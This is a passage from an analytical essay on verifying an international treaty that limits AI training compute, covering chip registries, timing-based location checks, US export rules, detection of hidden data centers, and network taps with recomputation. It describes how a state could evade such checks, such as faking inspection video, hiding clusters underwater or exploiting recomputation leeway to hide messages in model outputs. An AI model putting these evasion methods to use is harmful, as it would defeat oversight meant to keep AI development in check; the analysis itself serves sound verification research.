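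A 1 percent error in the count would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates the world's largest data center had in February 2025. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, that hardware could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours and 10²⁶ in two weeks. It could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold of the most permissive ban among the proposals compared above, in less than five months.

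The stock has grown since March. It tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the suppliers in Voronoi's chart shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year. If shipments only stayed at that level, the world's stock would have reached some 29 million by the end of September 2026, and 1 percent of it would be 290,000. At that pace, suppliers ship roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents a day, so if a manufacturer closes its books four days before its customers do, 200,000 will seem to be missing.

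Chip losses also make the count uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If that rate held everywhere, owners would replace about 90,000 of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents each year, and a state could hide a fair number of working chips among those reported as replaced.

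Still, chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. A nuclear plant handles powders and liquids that nobody can measure exactly, so a small discrepancy is normal. Chips are separate objects with numbers on them. If a fraction f of the chips in a registry has gone, a random check of n chips finds at least one missing with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips in a registry are missing, checking 300 randomly chosen entries gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the registry lists 50,000 chips or 20 million. If 0.1 percent are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

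Such a check can find only registered chips. If a state leaves 200,000 chips out of its opening declaration, both the opening stock and the declared stock will be 200,000 too low, so the accounts will still balance every year. A verifier would have to test the opening figure against other evidence, such as the past sales records of Nvidia and the memory makers.

Smuggling makes this harder because it can make the national totals wrong even when the world total is right. Researchers quoted by Epoch AI estimate, with much uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Epoch does not think smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would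 need to catch up with the big American cloud companies. But smuggling could supply a hidden cluster, and Epoch's total for China excludes smuggled chips.

### Timing a signal

A chip can help to show where it is. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, favored measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted *landmark server* at a known place asks the chip to attest and times the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

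distance ≤ 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds) / 2

If a chip answers a server within 1 millisecond over fiber, it is at most about 100 kilometers away. Processing and detours in the cable add delay, so the chip is usually much closer. With several servers, each response time gives a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. This is far less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because no signal can travel through fiber faster than light does. A cheater with the right equipment could use radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would allow for a distance of up to 150 kilometers.

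Even the smaller circle covers about 31,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Belgium. Shenzhen is well within 100 kilometers of Hong Kong, so a verifier could not tell from a fast reply to a server in Hong Kong which side of the boundary the chip is on. The method works better for distinguishing between distant countries. But a treaty verifier often wants to know whether a chip is still in its declared building, and timing is not precise enough to show that.

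The verifier cannot infer a chip's location from a slow answer, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may be delaying the reply on purpose. The verifier then has to send someone to look. A fast answer shows only that the key is nearby. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem, because a thief could put the key in a small device next to the landmark server while the chip worked in another country. Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary who took over a landmark server could invent the timings.

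A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

To enforce export controls, the United States can put its landmark servers in friendly countries and check only whether a chip is near one of them. Under a treaty, timing American chips in Texas or Chinese chips in Inner Mongolia to within a millisecond would require servers deep inside each country, on equipment the other side trusts.

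### What each method costs and catches

Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods for export enforcement. The judgments of intrusion and effectiveness in this table are theirs, apart from the explanations.

| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking records against documents | Low, since software can review most papers | Low | Low, because of forgery and shell companies |
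| Inspection on site | High, mostly labor | High | High |
| Remote video | Lower than a visit | Moderate, mainly during setup | Medium, because the host can stage or fake the video |
| Recalling random chips | Moderate: shipping, secure storage, trained staff | Moderate | High |
| Timing signals from the chip | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Low | High |

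A registry is cheap but unreliable on its own. Every other method depends on one, because an inspector who does not know which chips should be in a building cannot tell whether any are missing.

On-site inspection deserves its high rating only if inspectors do more than look at the equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of the missing ones, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should physically probe the equipment and check the credentials of the company's representatives against those the company submitted in advance. Inspectors could get stronger proof by running attestation on a sample of powered-on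 chips.

Video is easier to fake than an in-person visit, particularly now that AI can generate a convincing feed in real time. To make faking harder, Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each fixed camera in view of another and having auditors ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material, which suggests that rival states can accept cameras inside declared sites.

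In a random recall, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip with a particular serial number to a nearby office, such as an American embassy. If the chip arrives in time, it was probably in the country. By the sampling arithmetic above, 300 requests would probably expose a diversion of 1 percent of the chips. Researchers disagree about how reliable this method is. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges timed signals more robust than either mailed-in chips or video. It recommends a central timing system, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

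The ratings would change under a treaty between rivals. Avellar and Grunewald call timed signals noninvasive because they have an American regulator and a commercial customer in mind. If every Chinese chip reported to servers that Washington could read, Washington could track roughly where China's computing power was in real time. Random recalls would also rate worse, because a government would hesitate to put a chip back into its data center after a rival had held it for two days. Inspection is the most intrusive method, but the host can at least see what the inspectors do.

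### What American export controls require

Most foreign owners of American AI chips do not have to prove where their chips are. Exporters need a license for many destinations and must file details of each shipment and investigate warning signs about a buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces these rules, does not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. The exception is a group of preapproved data centers, which must keep logs and report twice a year. A researcher told AI Frontiers that BIS cannot reliably know where chips end up after the first export.

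In November 2026 the US government extended the rules to what overseas data centers do with the chips. Certain shipments now need a license if the data center supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a license when it starts serving such a company with covered chips it already has. BIS could therefore know where every covered chip is and still miss a violation, because the license requirement can depend on who uses the chips.

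The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the bill at the time of her report.

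The version that a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner who had moved chips elsewhere might know when to bring them back. The objection seems fair if the department chooses audits alone.

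In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also reported. Engineers had already demonstrated a rudimentary timing system on H100s.

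Tracking is technically possible for recent chips when the manufacturer cooperates and the owner is a company that wants to keep buying. Nobody has shown that it works against a government that has its own chip laboratories and controls the local network. CSET thinks researchers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings, and expects it mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. That is a reasonable aim for export controls, where preventing any diversion is a gain, but a treaty partner would want to know that no large stock of chips had escaped tracking.

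CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. China would presumably want a say in the certification. The Chip Security Act also covers only chips sent abroad, while five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute and keep much of it at home. Under a treaty, the United States would have to track those companies' chips in the same way it is preparing to track foreign buyers' chips.

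## Finding undeclared data centers

A registry covers only the chips entered in it. About a million H100-equivalents may have no traceable owner, and a state that wanted a secret cluster would put such chips in an undeclared building. Its rival would have to find that building largely from outside, using satellites, signals intelligence and other methods that don't require the other state's cooperation, which arms controllers call *national technical means*. A treaty can make these methods work better. Wasil and colleagues suggest that each side promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as in the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

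### What shows from outside

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. In good satellite images an analyst can count the fans on the cooling units and estimate how much computing they support:

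power for computers = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch's analysts expect theirs to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. They once got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

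Construction also takes months, and free, frequently updated satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Knowing where to look is harder. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. American operators need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often publish these permits. Epoch built its survey of data centers this way. The survey's estimated coverage by 3 December 2026 is 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. An intelligence agency has better images and other sources, but it would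 lack one of the easiest starting points in places where local governments don't publish permits.

Electricity records can also help identify a data center, which draws about the same power around the clock, while an office uses much less at night. Wasil and colleagues expect that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use would give a rough estimate of its computation. They cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But a state would have to get the records from its rival's utilities or steal them, and the records may not include a site with its own generators. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

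Purchases can point to a site before it starts operating. Customs officers might notice a region importing far more AI hardware than its declared data centers need, and banks could report large orders, as they already report suspected money laundering. Domestically made chips don't pass through customs, and shell companies can disguise the payments, but data centers also need other specialized equipment, and records from the suppliers of that equipment may help.

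Signals intelligence is of limited help because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay inside the building. The outside connection carries only modest, intermittent traffic, such as software updates, and an operator can eliminate even that. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first.

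### How small a site can be and still be found

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed how these signs fade as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers | Little else of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
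| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A 12-meter shipping container |

The largest site in the table stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. Its 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, but cooling them takes equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s doesn't have this mismatch, and one with 100 has no distinctive features that a photograph could show. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

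Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their main evidence comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

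The sample contained only four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program able to find half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program found, which makes its miss rate for those sites hard to estimate. Even if it found 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could plausibly be nearly 10 percent. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

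Even if the limit for satellite detection turned out to be somewhat lower, it would still be far above the thresholds in some proposed rules. The MIRI draft would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and no satellite could find a cluster near that size. Miotti's plan would prohibit hardware faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and satellites could help enforce that. Negotiators who want the stricter rule would have to rely on chip tracking and on people who know about such clusters.

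### Three hundred false alarms

A search also has to avoid accusing everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Suppose there are 30,000, that two of them contain hidden AI clusters, and that a test flags 90 percent of hidden clusters but also 1 percent of innocent sites. Then

true finds = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alarms = 29,998 × 0.01 ≈ 300

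A flagged site would have only a 0.6 percent chance of being a hidden cluster. Each false alarm would also give one state a reason to ask the other for entry to a building that has nothing to do with the treaty.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first source's. Suppose satellite images, power records and purchase records each work as well as the test above.

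| A site is suspect if it fails | Clusters found, of 2 | False alarms | Chance that a suspect site is a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, used alone | 1.80 | 300 | 0.6% |
| Both of two tests | 1.62 | 3 | 35% |
| All of three tests | 1.46 | 0.03 | 98% |
| At least two of three tests | 1.94 | 9 | 18% |

Requiring every test to agree removes the false alarms but misses more clusters. The last rule looks like the best compromise, since it finds more than any single test and leaves only about 11 buildings to investigate.

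Real sources will rarely be this independent. A cryptocurrency mine has large fans and a constant power draw, so it would tend to fail both the satellite test and the power test. If 30 percent of the innocent sites that fail one also fail the other, 90 false alarms remain instead of three. Misses can overlap as well, because an operator who disguises the cooling equipment will probably also avoid the public grid. A satellite image and an employee's report are less likely to be wrong about the same sites, so a verifier would learn more from combining those.

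The example makes the verifier's job look easier than it is in other ways. Clymer's program found none of the small sites it was tried on, whereas the example assumes a detection rate of 90 percent. The 30,000 candidates also include only known data centers, and a hidden cluster may look like a warehouse. Among a million ordinary buildings, the same test would raise 10,000 false alarms.

Large sites are easier in both respects. According to the same estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. The test would wrongly flag 3 to 13 of them, and inspectors could reasonably visit that many.

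### Sites designed to escape notice

Detection is less certain when a state tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could then completely rule out a secret facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They stress that there is little research on deliberate concealment.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model in sealed pods on the seabed. The technology exists on a small scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company, Highlander, runs pods of about 400 servers off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each. No independently verified underwater pod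 has reached 2 megawatts.

Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s on land, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a fiber connection, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could compensate with large amounts of spare equipment, but this would take a lot of money and time.

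Once the pods were running, the waste heat would seldom give them away. The warming of the water is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released per second, c the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster, and d the depth to which the water mixes. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and by 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. In most open coastal water, the current would dilute the heat until the warming was smaller than natural variation.

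Sound is a somewhat better clue. The pods' transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might detect this from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that distance, the sensor would usually be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms hum at the same pitch, so inspectors would probably need a sonar survey of the seabed to confirm a detection. Teague and colleagues suggest that a treaty could provide for shared hydrophones and surveys, and that refusing them would look suspicious. But a navy might refuse only because hydrophones near its coast could also pick up its submarines.

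An undersea data center would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables it would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped broadcasting. Relatively few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can monitor those yards too. This surveillance would miss a cable laid before the treaty began, but it would probably still detect repeated maintenance visits.

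Teague and colleagues conclude that a frontier cluster is much harder to hide on the seabed than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where staff can repair machines and deliveries attract less attention. This difference matters more than whether an underwater site is technically possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the overall chance of catching a violator as roughly the chance of detection on the easiest route left open, because a sensible violator will choose that route. Better ocean monitoring would therefore add little while disguised buildings on land remained harder to find than underwater sites.

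### People who know

Even a disguised data center needs people to design, equip and run it. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification that could each, if fully developed, cover a whole agreement on large-scale AI. Three of these depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements because a determined state could get around them. Koopmanschap and Barten rely more on satellites, but mainly for large, undisguised sites.

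An AI project can involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 credits 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credits 1,254. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 287 people has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the earlier formula for finding missing chips gives a 94 percent chance that at least one of them does. That chance falls to 25 percent if each person has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, and to 18 percent if the project needs only 20 people with a 1 percent chance each.

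A state running a secret project would tell as few people as possible, and it would choose loyal staff and watch them to reduce the chance that any one of them exposes it. These chances are not really independent, since one arrest can frighten everyone else. AI systems that write software and run experiments may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs, although Baker and colleagues expect that it would still need managers, builders and maintenance workers.

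Money can encourage people to report undeclared data centers. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Someone who told a rival power about a secret government project would also have to fear a charge of treason, which the Merrill Lynch informants did not. A treaty could require both states to protect such informants, but a government that is already breaking the treaty might well break that promise too.

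Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to find a safe way to contact the inspectors. Interviewers can compare accounts for inconsistencies, but how well this works depends on how well the staff can lie. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help but warn that governments could easily abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without waiting for a treaty. But their findings are hard for anyone else to check, and under the same agreement, a state with strong agencies would have more assurance that others were complying than a state with weak ones. An international inspectorate could reduce this imbalance only if states shared intelligence with it.

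Each kind of evidence can make the others more useful. For instance, a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, and that company's employees would then know about the site.

### Training spread over many sites

A state could also avoid having one conspicuous building by training a single model at several smaller sites, but keeping the copies of the model synchronized is difficult. The model of one trillion weights described earlier takes up two terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange everything after each one, the chips are idle most of the time. If they exchange only after every 100 steps, the transfers add about 8 percent to the training time. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the method works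 only if the developer can combine them without losing too much of what each has learned.

Baker and colleagues see the "growing success" of decentralized training as a challenge to inspections that search for hidden clusters. MIRI expects further advances to make indirect monitoring of data centers less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten add that decentralized training may eventually allow developers to use consumer graphics cards as well as AI chips. None of this establishes that a state could already train a frontier model across many secret sites, and it would be a mistake to design a treaty on the assumption that it could or that it couldn't.

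Splitting a project across more sites helps the violator only if the smaller sites are hard enough to find to outweigh their greater number. If a verifier has a 5 percent chance of finding any one site, it has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 sites and a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 100. If the chance per site falls to 0.1 percent, the chance of finding at least one of 100 is about 10 percent. Based on the site sizes in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, dividing 100,000 H100-equivalents into 100 sites of 1,000 could well reduce the violator's overall risk of detection by satellite.

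Splitting a hidden data center into smaller sites would protect it less well against some detection methods than others. More sites need more staff and more deliveries, and data exchanged between copies of the model would have to travel between sites instead of staying inside one building. Signals intelligence might detect large transfers at regular intervals even if analysts could not read them. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowers and chip tracking to remain effective when the clusters are fairly small. A system that tracks only AI chips would miss a network of thousands of consumer devices, but a network that large would probably involve many accomplices.

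Chip tracking also shortens the search for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors account for every new chip, they need to search only when the agreement begins. The stock of hidden chips could not grow after that, although better algorithms would let its owner do more and more with it.

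## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even after inspectors have found every data center and counted every chip, they still do not know what the chips are computing. Under a low cap, a large declared site could finish a forbidden training run overnight. So if nobody checked the work at declared sites, a state would have little reason to risk a secret one.

Baker and colleagues divide this task into confirming that the declared work took place as described and confirming that it accounts for everything the chips did. The second check is needed because an operator could describe nine jobs truthfully and leave out a tenth that violates the treaty.

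### Repeating parts of a training run

Later designs draw heavily on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer keeps enough information about every training run to reproduce it. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, read their snapshots, and ask the developer which run each snapshot came from. They then repeat a short segment of that run to check whether it produces the recorded weights.

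Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, but repeating a few segments takes far less. If the developer of a three-month run saves the weights every hour, the run has about 2,160 segments, and repeating 20 of them takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. Inventing a false history is hard because each segment starts from the weights that the previous one produced, but it may be possible. Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to detect code and data designed to fool such partial checks.

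The scheme also works only if the snapshots are genuine. The operator has physical control of the chips, and a company from the rival state may have designed them. Much of the later research is about getting evidence that does not depend on trusting the chip.

### Where to collect the evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and the other three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between machines, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

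Features inside the chip could give the most detailed view, because they could log which program and model the chip ran. Simple security features are already common, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. Companies use it against ordinary hackers, but a treaty would require much stronger security. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon. They didn't add or move any components, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya also points out that arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, whereas AI processors are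 among the most complex.

Sensors outside the chip avoid this problem but reveal less. Power use can help distinguish training from inference, and it limits how much computation the chips could have done. The figures given earlier, 50 megawatts for 40,000 H100s, work out to 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 8.7 gigawatt-hours. A site with 100,000 of these chips uses about 1,100 gigawatt-hours a year at full power. If the verifier's estimate of the electricity needed for the declared work is off by 1 percent, the error is 11 gigawatt-hours, which is enough to conceal the run.

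Cankaya expects that totals of this kind, including a model's total training compute, will not be enough against covert development. That seems right for rules about uses and for low thresholds. But a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use nearly 870 gigawatt-hours, about four fifths of the site's yearly supply, which is too much for any plausible accounting error to hide. Power metering could therefore be more useful than Cankaya suggests if negotiators chose one of the higher caps.

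Human inspectors can start work immediately. They can check seals, cables and serial numbers, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Every hardware method also depends on inspectors. A network tap, for example, is useless if the operator has secretly laid a second cable that bypasses it.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | Which program and model the chip ran | Simple versions in use; a version fit for rivals would probably take years and new chips | Both states trust the chip's designer and factory |
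| Network taps | What data entered and left a group of machines | Most parts on sale; complete system untested | Each state trusts its own devices, and both inspect simple optical parts |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computation took place, and of what type | Meters exist; reliable analysis does not | The verifier trusts the sensors and its estimate of normal power use |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the equipment is installed and wired as declared | Available now | The host admits a rival's staff to its data centers |

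Taps look like the best compromise for a treaty that has to work with existing chips, and Cankaya's design centers on them.

### From a customer's request to a verdict

The operator and the verifier first agree on a group of machines that can communicate with the outside only through known cables. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The two parties then install *network taps* on those cables. These devices copy the passing data without interrupting it.

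A customer's request travels down the cable to the machines, which run the model and send back an answer. The tap cuts all the traffic on the cable into pieces, without separating this exchange from software updates or other customers' traffic. It computes a *hash* of each piece, a code that is typically 32 bytes long. If anyone later changes a single letter in a piece, its hash will be completely different, and there is no practical way to calculate the piece from the hash. The hash is therefore a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which job.

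Very short records are an exception, because the verifier could guess them. If each hash covered a single token from a chatbot, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for the match. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single specialized chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each record, or hashing many packets of data together.

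The operator will worry that the verifier's tap sends out more than hashes. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the data and checks that the two sets match. Neither state has to trust the other's electronics. They only have to agree on a few simple optical parts, and either side can examine the glass under a microscope.

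Later, perhaps years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The operator delivers the records to a sealed room in the data center from which only an agreed result can leave. (Cankaya would replace the room with mathematical tools called zero-knowledge proofs if they become efficient enough.) The room holds at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party.

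Each set of computers hashes the records again, which exposes any alteration. It then performs *recomputation*, running the declared model on the recorded request to see whether it produces the recorded answer. If it does, the computers check that the work was permitted. This might only require looking the model up on an approved list, but enforcing a ban on certain uses could require an AI auditor to read the exchange. The room releases a verdict only if all the computers agree.

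Recomputing a frontier model's answers takes powerful chips, which nobody can fully vet. A sabotaged chip could skip the computation and return the recorded answer it was supposed to check. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer therefore sends the request to the powerful chips but withholds the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself.

An operator fails a check outright if a record is missing or does not match its hash. If a recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides would have to investigate. They would also investigate if the computers disagreed with one another.

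The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, so it cannot falsify only those. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to guess what future software will be able to detect. These checks assume what cryptographers call a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. A state willing to break the treaty openly can disconnect the taps.

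### Computation that never reaches the outer cable

Tapping the connection between the data center and the outside world is the cheapest option. Such a tap makes the results of secret computation hard to get out but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly prevent the computation itself. This is a serious obstacle to getting a two-terabyte trained model out, but some results are tiny. For example, a team that secretly tested a new training method might need to learn only whether it worked.

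The verifier can also tap the networks inside the building. A tap on the storage network would record which models and datasets the machines load. The links that join chips into one large processor carry the intermediate results of training, and a sample of that traffic could expose a large secret run. But these links carry too much data to record in full, and inside a rack they are often copper, which a glass splitter cannot tap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of Google's AI chips, more than 9,000 of which can work together in one pod. If inspectors tapped only the links between pods, a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any of its data crossing a tap.

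Another approach is to leave no memory free for a secret job. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it and times the replies. A machine that also holds a hidden model doesn't have room for all the random data, so it has to fetch the missing pieces from somewhere slower. Reading local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes about 1,000 to 2,000. Filling and checking the fast memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, during which the chips can do no other work, and solid-state drives take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

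The verifier could also add up the declared work and check whether the chips would have had time for anything else. As with the power meter, the weakness of this accounting is that the verifier has to know how efficiently the chips were running. Recomputation would help, since it can reveal how many requests the chips were processing at once.

### Why two chips give different answers

The same model can give slightly different results on different chips, which complicates recomputation. Computers round numbers, and the order of an addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

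An AI chip splits a sum with thousands of terms among many small units that work in parallel. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the chip is processing together. Different splits can give minutely different results. Occasionally such a difference changes which word the model picks, and everything it writes after that may differ too. A check by recomputation would then fail even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

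If the verifier accepts answers that are nearly the same, a cheater can exploit the leeway, for instance by hiding messages in a model's outputs. Statistical methods can limit this leeway. In a 2025 method by Rinberg and colleagues, the verifier repeats the request with the same random numbers that the operator used to choose among likely words, then checks how plausible each recorded word is. For a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5 percent of the information in the output unexplained, or about 0.1 bits per token out of a possible 17.

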